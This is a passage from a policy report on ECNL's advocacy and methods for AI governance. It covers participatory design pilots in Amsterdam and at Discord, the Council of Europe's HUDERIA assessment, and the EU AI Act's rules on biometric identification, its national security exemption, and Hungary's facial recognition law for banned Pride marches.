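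ECNL's guidance also contains a tension over how much participants can decide. *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), ECNL's article announcing the new version of the Framework, calls engagement meaningful only if it produces concrete results, which can include dropping a system whose risks cannot be mitigated. Yet the Framework lets organisers limit what is open to change as long as they say so in advance. A city could therefore announce that it will not consider cancelling a system and invite residents to discuss only the details.

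### The pilots in Amsterdam and at Discord

Amsterdam tested the Framework on a "scan bike", a bicycle with cameras that recognise objects in the street such as building containers, scaffolding and portable toilets. It began in August 2023 with a survey about camera images, which 862 members of its research panel answered (City of Amsterdam, 2024). About two-thirds were positive about scanning cars, and a majority wanted people and number plates made unrecognisable. The city also used the survey to recruit residents for the later stages, so they had already volunteered for municipal research.

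ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) reports that about 40 respondents then joined a focus group. A panel of 15, chosen to include supporters and critics of AI, took part in the design sessions. Amsterdam set aside €30,000 for participation and required bidders for the AI contract to help involve the public.

The panel asked for lights and recognisable stickers on the bike, and the city added them. ECNL also reports changes to data retention and to where, when and how often the system scans. The City of Amsterdam says participants discussed four options for handling data, from storing many images to keeping only locations, but it does not say which one it chose. The city also added a step to its decision-making to inform its leadership of residents' concerns. In a street experiment in July 2024, many residents still did not fully understand what the bike was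 for.

Some members of the focus group questioned whether the city should use the technology at all. The team let them discuss this, which ECNL presents as a success of the method. Neither account describes a point at which the residents could have stopped the project. Both report greater trust among participants but give no before-and-after figures.

The other pilot, with the chat platform Discord, which is popular with gamers, took place in 2023 and 2024 and dealt with AI models for detecting bullying and harassment, particularly involving teenagers. According to Discord's *Designing safer player spaces with AI*, the company and ECNL held six events with players, teenagers from partner organisations, human rights advocates and AI specialists. Participants explained that a message that seems aggressive may be friendly banter and that teenage slang can change within a week. A model trained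 on last year's messages could therefore mistake jokes for harassment and miss real harassment.

It is unclear whether the pilot changed Discord's products. ECNL and SocietyInside write that the company promised to use the feedback in its products and report on the changes. Discord says only that it is reviewing the findings and looking for ways to include them in its safety process, and names no product it has changed. It created an AI safety team within its policy department in 2024 but does not attribute this to the pilot. ECNL stresses that it was testing its Framework, not auditing the company.

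### HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method

ECNL had raised the problem of weak assessments before it wrote either method. While a Council of Europe committee was preparing the Council's AI treaty, ECNL and the American research institute Data & Society advised the committee on an assessment covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law (HUDERIA).

Data & Society and ECNL's *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights* supported assessing AI's effects on human rights but warned against relying too heavily on assessments. No assessment can predict every harm, and few organisations assess a system both before and after launch. Without a set method, a developer may choose whatever timing and approach suit it. It may also use the assessment to legitimise a plan it never intended to change. The paper argued that an assessment creates accountability only if someone else can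 question the developer, judge its answers and impose consequences. The two organisations wanted public agencies and the public to have that role, and marginalised groups to help decide whether and when to deploy a system.

The method begins with a context-based risk analysis. In a draft outline, the Council of Europe described this as a first check on whether a system is likely to pose significant risks, considering their scale, scope and likelihood. Systems that pose little risk can then receive less scrutiny.

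The version of HUDERIA that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024 makes stakeholder engagement one of its main parts. This engagement is meant to help assessors understand possible harms and test their safeguards against people's experience. But HUDERIA is non-binding guidance and gives affected people no veto over deployment. The method reflects ECNL and Data & Society's support for consultation, perhaps because of their advocacy, but does not include the shared decision-making they had asked for.

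### How well the methods hold up

ECNL's methods depend on organisations doing more than the law requires, since consultation is optional and deployers assess themselves. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, a report for a coalition of Spanish civil society groups, Russo Botero and Scott (2025) warn that a self-assessment with so few procedural requirements could become a box-ticking exercise. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) called for outside engagement throughout the FRIA and for public consultation on the official template.

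These organisations are advocates, but independent evidence supports their concern. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on interviews with people who develop, sell and use AI in areas such as asylum, education and employment. Riehle's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the agency concluded self-assessments are often insufficient because people lack the necessary knowledge or may aim for minimal compliance. A good guide can help with missing knowledge, but it is much less useful against an organisation that wants to do the minimum, since that organisation can ignore it.

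Even a conscientious deployer may assess too few rights and too few groups of people. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argue in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 that the Act identifies. They also emphasise intersectionality, the way disadvantages combine. In the benefit example, the city might compare migrants with other claimants and women with men, and still overlook an especially high error rate among migrant women.

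The Netherlands has the most relevant practical experience. Its government paid for trials of the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a similar tool in which staff with technical, privacy and ethics roles discuss an algorithm with a facilitator. Straatman, who facilitated sessions, said in an interview published by the Government of the Netherlands (2024) that staff weigh costs and benefits together, leave a written record of the decision, and become more aware of ethical questions. The government's report on the trials also found a strong need for public bodies to share their knowledge, for example when several municipalities use the same algorithm.

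Muis, Kamphorst and Straatman (2025), in *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector*, also call for an informal community where users of the method can exchange advice. Their paper is useful because it draws on actual sessions, but it is not an outside evaluation. The Dutch interior ministry had commissioned their university department to help run the sessions, and Muis and Straatman later advised on ECNL's guide. Better discussion and record-keeping also may not change a decision, since a team may understand the risks well and still deploy the system.

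The same caution applies to the Framework's pilots, because the published accounts come from organisations that took part. They do show that participation can change details of a design. In Amsterdam, it also added months to the usual development time. At €30,000 per system, participation alone would cost a city with ten such systems €300,000. ECNL concedes that nobody knows whether the approach would work for all AI systems.

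Consultation can be done more cheaply, but it may then leave out the people most affected. In the Framework, Lindsey Andersen of the advisory organisation BSR suggests that companies use their existing user research. That could work for Discord, but it would be less useful for a welfare algorithm, whose users are caseworkers, or for a camera bike that records anyone in the street. Municipalities could share the cost of assessing a common system, but each would still have to check who lives there and what its officials do with the results.

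No known study measures whether ECNL's guide, the Framework or comparable assessments change decisions to deploy AI. To find out, researchers would need to follow similar projects that do and don't use these methods and count how many organisations alter, delay or abandon their systems. They could start with voluntary assessments, without waiting for the first compulsory FRIAs.

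## ECNL on biometric surveillance, counterterrorism and the national security exemption

ECNL wanted a ban on some kinds of AI surveillance rather than an impact assessment. The most disputed is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by their face, gait or similar traits. Police can do this live, as people walk past a camera, or later from recordings. The AI Act restricts live identification by police far more than identification from recordings, and it covers neither when the purpose is exclusively national security.

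### The bans ECNL asked for in 2021

The Commission's draft banned only live identification by police in public places, and it made exceptions for missing children, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes. In July 2021, Wisniak asked for much wider bans on:

- automated recognition of people in publicly accessible places, live or from recordings, whoever does it and for whatever reason;
- biometric systems that sort people by traits such as ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation;
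- emotion recognition and social scoring;
- risk assessment tools in criminal justice and asylum.

The EU's data protection authorities had already made similar demands. Wisniak also objected that the draft's definition of public places left out the internet, where software can identify activists from their photographs.

She argued that governments often turn such tools on dissidents, activists and racial minorities, who then risk detention or worse. Limiting cameras to places with signs of a threat could worsen this, because police would probably put them in poor and migrant neighbourhoods that they already patrol heavily. She also found no public evidence that facial recognition helps find missing children or stop crime and terrorism. Police and intelligence services keep many of their results secret, so the lack of public evidence does not prove that the tools fail, but the secrecy leaves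 the public unable to judge whether the benefits justify the intrusion.

### Live identification by police

Article 5 of the final Act bans police from identifying people live in publicly accessible places unless this is strictly necessary to:

- find particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- avert a specific and serious danger to people's lives or safety that is about to materialise, or a terrorist attack that is a real threat now or in the foreseeable future;
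- locate or identify a suspect in one of 16 kinds of crime, such as murder or terrorism, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

The police can use the technology under these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing some or all of the uses. A state can also set stricter conditions or allow none. Where the law allows a use, the police must complete a FRIA and register the system in the non-public part of the EU database. For each use, they need approval from a court or an independent administrative authority, which must find the use necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, they can start immediately but must request approval within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They can't base a decision that harms someone on a match alone.

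ECNL and its two partners wrote in April 2024 that police could skip the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in urgent cases. The final text is stricter, since urgency lets police postpone registration and approval but not the assessment. They also feared that governments would use the Act to legalise facial recognition that data protection authorities had blocked. That is plausible, because Article 5 gives governments a list of purposes they could copy into national law.

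Parliament's June 2023 text banned live identification in public places without exceptions, while several governments wanted more exceptions than the Act now contains. Investigate Europe, a team of journalists that obtained minutes of Council ambassadors' meetings, reported that in November 2023 seven countries, including France, Italy and Hungary, tried to lengthen the list of crimes. Greece wanted to exclude prisons and border zones from any ban.

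ECNL's other demands succeeded only in part. The Act bans social scoring. It also bans biometric systems that infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, but with an exception for law enforcement. France had argued that police must be able to search for someone wearing a religious or political symbol if that person is involved in violent extremism or poses a terrorist risk. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education. Police may not use software to predict that someone will commit a crime purely by profiling them, but they may use it to support an officer's own assessment. Authorities may continue to risk-score asylum seekers if they meet the Act's requirements for high-risk uses.

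### Identification from recordings

The Act also treats identification from recordings as a high-risk use. Police who search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person need approval from a court or administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need approval for the initial identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, such as a robber's face recorded by a shop's camera. The Act does not limit these searches to a list of serious crimes, so a petty theft can be enough. It forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal case, a threat of crime or a missing person.

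The AI Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027. Until then, the main limits come from national law and the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police.

Live use arguably warrants stricter rules because it exposes everyone who passes to an immediate stop or arrest, whereas police can more easily confine a search of recordings to one incident. But a protester whom police identify from a recording two days after a march still loses their anonymity. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan calls the distinction arbitrary and warns that police could identify protesters from recordings without suspecting them of a crime. The rule against untargeted searches should prevent this, but it gives little protection where attending the protest is itself an offence.

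### Counterterrorism

The argument for these tools is strongest after an attack or a kidnapping. Investigators may have thousands of hours of footage and very little time, and software can search for a face much faster than officers can. Identification might also prevent an attack. ECNL's *Technology and Counter-Terrorism* (2022) quotes the US senator Dianne Feinstein, who argued after 11 September 2001 that the hijackers had gone undetected because the authorities could not identify them. In 2017 the UN Security Council obliged states to collect biometric data to identify terrorists, and by 2021, 118 of the UN's 193 members had introduced biometric systems for counterterrorism. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the American think tank CSIS expects AI to strengthen this work further, though often at substantial risk to privacy and civil liberties.

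ECNL's 2022 study looked at how such systems affect civil society in India, Jordan, Mexico, Thailand, Türkiye, Uganda and Ukraine. Local organisations answered a common set of questions, and ECNL compared their reports. They found that:

- authorities in India, Mexico, Türkiye and Uganda had used facial recognition in connection with at least one protest, and politicians in Thailand and Ukraine had proposed it;
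- India, Jordan, Mexico, Thailand and Ukraine had national biometric databases or were developing them, usually for reasons unrelated to terrorism;
- Thailand and Uganda required biometric data from anyone who wanted a SIM card, and Mexico had done so until its Supreme Court struck the rule down in April 2022;
- Indian NGOs needed a number from the national biometric database to receive foreign donations.

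ECNL was mainly concerned that governments reuse the data they collect. A fingerprint someone gives to collect a pension can later help the police find them, and police can run facial recognition on footage they recorded before they had the software. The study also criticised foreign funding, such as the €60 million the EU gave Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire for biometric identity registers, and called on donors to make such funding conditional on human rights safeguards.

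ECNL chose countries with known problems and did not check its partners' findings independently, so the study cannot show how common these abuses are worldwide. The partners found no definite case of border guards stopping an activist because of biometrics or a terrorist watchlist, although ECNL notes that such cases are often secret. ECNL also asserts that there is little or no evidence that biometric tools catch terrorists, but it did not investigate how well the tools work. The study has better evidence of misuse, and its protest cases support the concern ECNL had raised about the AI Act a year earlier.

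### How national security left the Act

The Commission's draft excluded only AI for exclusively military purposes. Later in 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council, added an exclusion for national security, citing the EU treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. There are also practical arguments for the exclusion. Voters hold national governments responsible for preventing attacks, and an intelligence service may expose its methods if it has to document them for a regulator.

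ECNL responded in March 2022 with its own version of Article 2, published in *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*. Seven other organisations endorsed it, including EDRi and Access Now. The amendment would have narrowed the military exclusion to defence operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy. Under any national security exemption, EU law would still have applied to activities that it already covers. In its explanation, ECNL also called for each exemption to be assessed for necessity and proportionality, but the proposed article did not include this test or specify who would apply it.

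ECNL argued that the Act would not interfere with security policy because it mostly sets basic requirements for products, such as accuracy and robustness. A developer also can't know in advance whether a customer will use a system to investigate a drug gang or a bomb threat. ECNL's example was Pegasus, spyware whose official purpose is national security. Governments have allegedly also used and abused it in ordinary law enforcement.

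ECNL then turned to Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law in London, for a legal opinion. Korff (2022), in *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments*, reasoned as follows:

1. In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the screening of airline passengers' data. According to Korff, the judgment means that an AI system nobody can explain violates the right to an effective remedy, because people cannot challenge its results.
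2. The Act should therefore ban unexplainable systems from any decision that significantly affects people's rights.
3. When a government imposes duties on bodies that EU law covers, such as telecoms companies or the EU police agency Europol, those duties must respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, even if the aim is national security.
4. The Act should therefore apply to exchanges between these bodies and national security agencies. Otherwise governments could use the exemption to get around it.

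Korff also saw no justification for exempting military AI at all, which went further than ECNL's amendment. His argument about companies' duties rests on settled case law. The proposed ban has weaker support because it extends a judgment about passenger data to every significant decision. Neither argument proves that the EU had to regulate software that an intelligence service builds and runs itself.

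In November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", according to minutes obtained by Investigate Europe. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position at a later meeting. Slovenia had already put the exclusion into the Council's text, so the minutes are better evidence of why it survived than of its origin. ECNL kept up the pressure with the September 2023 letter on the rule of law, which also asked for the Act to cover national security. An unnamed source in Parliament told the journalists that this had been one of the toughest battles and that Parliament had lost.

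The final Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies to any kind of organisation, including private contractors as well as state agencies. If a system also has other uses, the Act still applies to those uses.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The same dispute arose over the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more members. An early draft excluded AI for national defence. Korff conceded that the organisation's founding statute keeps defence outside its mandate, but pointed out that its existing human rights treaties still apply to military matters. He therefore thought the new exclusion would be a step backwards.

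The final convention excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights obligations. ECNL and its partners believe that the AI Act "tipped the scales" in favour of the national security clause. The timing is consistent with this view, since the convention's negotiators finished after the EU had agreed the AI Act's text. But many of the same governments took part in both negotiations and may have wanted the same result in each.

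ECNL later helped write guidance that partly fills this gap. ECNL's *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation* describes the organization's contribution to a Council of Europe handbook on AI and human rights, particularly the chapter on law enforcement and public security. The chapter covers intelligence work, counterterrorism and surveillance. The handbook explains how existing human rights law applies to these uses and creates no new obligations.

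### How far the exemption reaches

ECNL has called the exemption a "digital rights-free zone". Some lawyers think this goes too far. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, agrees that the clause arguably conflicts with EU case law but expects other laws to limit its effect. In 2020, in a case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, the Court of Justice ruled on laws that made telecoms companies keep their customers' data. It held that only activities the state carries out itself, without involving private companies, fall outside EU law on national security grounds. Vogiatzoglou concludes that EU data protection law and the Charter still apply when an intelligence service feeds an AI system data that a company or the police originally collected. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU member state, has no national security exclusion.

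The Court also distinguishes national security from public security. A threat to national security must be capable of seriously destabilising the country's fundamental structures, as terrorism can, and it must be genuine and present or foreseeable. The general risk of crime or unrest does not qualify. A government that called every demonstration a national security matter would therefore have difficulty defending that claim in court.

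Getting to court may be the harder part, since people rarely know that an intelligence service has used AI on them. The Court's rulings also concerned telecoms data. In *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, Prabu and Wisniak (2026) of ECNL treat it as an open question whether the rulings extend to AI, and recommend test cases to find out.

Prabu and Wisniak's examples show how broadly governments can interpret national security. In 2018, Spain cited it when refusing to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. In 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to grant access. Serbia, which is not in the EU, gave the same reason when it denied its equality commissioner access to a welfare algorithm. Both governments were trying to keep information secret, and both systems predate the Act. Prabu and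 Wisniak do not identify any government that has openly relied on the Act's exemption, though they point out that such programmes are often classified.

### One product, three users

Suppose a company sells a program that compares faces on camera with a list of wanted people. A police force uses it live in a railway station to find a man who is planning a bombing. Another force runs it on recordings of a robbery. An intelligence service uses it to follow a suspected foreign agent around a city.

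| | Police, live | Police, recordings | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status under the Act | Banned, unless an exception and a national law allow it | High-risk | Outside the Act if the purpose is exclusively national security |
| Approval | Court or independent authority; in an emergency, request within 24 hours | Court or administrative authority within 48 hours; none to identify a possible suspect for the first time | None under the Act |
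| FRIA | Before use | Before first use, from December 2027 | None |
| Registration | Non-public database | Non-public database, from December 2027 | None |
| Other limits | Charter, Law Enforcement Directive | Charter, Law Enforcement Directive | National law, European Convention on Human Rights, and possibly EU data protection law |

The railway station example shows why the approval has to be specific. If 100,000 passengers pass through in a day and the program wrongly matches one in 10,000, it will flag ten innocent people. Officers looking for one bomber can check ten people. With a list of thousands of minor offenders, the program would probably make many more false matches, and the reason for scanning everyone would be much weaker.

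The intelligence service loses its exemption if it starts running searches for the police in ordinary criminal cases, because its purpose is no longer exclusively national security. Vogiatzoglou argues that EU data protection law may also apply if the service's pictures come from the railway company's cameras. She expects companies to need separate versions of their systems for exempt and ordinary customers, and doubts that the exempt version would be profitable. A company could avoid the cost of a second version by selling the one that complies with the Act to the intelligence service, the police and the railway company, but the intelligence service would still have no duty to use it as the Act requires.

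### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that tests the boundary between live and recorded identification. The law in effect bans LGBTQI+ demonstrations such as Budapest Pride and makes attending one an infraction, or minor offence. It also lets police use facial recognition for every infraction, where previously they could use it only for infractions that carried a custodial sentence.

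ECNL and its partners analysed the law in EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*. Police can send a still image, for example from their video of a march, directly to a system run by the state forensic institute. The system compares the face with a database built from sources such as identity cards, passports and driving licences, and returns the five closest matches. The police then choose the one they think is the suspect. Under the institute's standard procedure, two experts must independently agree on a match, but the automatic route lacks this safeguard.

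Whether the Hungarian system counts as live identification depends on timing. The Act's definition includes short delays, so that police can't evade the ban by waiting a few minutes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. ECNL and its partners argue that the system could identify marchers while they are still marching, and that nothing in the law prevents this. They acknowledge that this assumes police could connect to the database on the spot, and they filed a freedom of information request to check. ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) nevertheless presents live identification as a fact.

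Article 5 also applies only to law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of criminal offences, so Hungary could argue that an infraction is not a crime. ECNL and its partners reply that European courts consider the nature of the offence and the penalty as well as how national law classifies it, and that organising a banned assembly is a crime in Hungary anyway. Their reading fits the law's purpose, because excluding infractions from the ban would let police use live facial recognition more freely against a jaywalker than against a suspected murderer.

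The Commission took a narrower view of the question. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports that a spokesperson said legality would depend on whether police identified people live or retrospectively. Brando Benifei, an MEP who negotiated the Act, thought the Hungarian law appeared to allow something the Act clearly bans. If the Commission decides that the identification is retrospective, the Act will offer protesters little protection for now, because its rules on recordings do not apply until December 2027. Protesters would have to rely on the Law Enforcement Directive and the Charter, which ECNL and its partners believe Hungary's law also violates.

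In September 2025, before a Pride march in Pécs, ECNL, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings, which can bring a member state before the Court of Justice. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* reported that participants faced fines of up to €500 and organisers up to a year in prison. The groups were still asking in February 2026, according to Prabu and Wisniak. Hungary had not invoked the national security exemption by then, and it would have had a weak case because a peaceful march is not capable of seriously destabilising the structures of the state.
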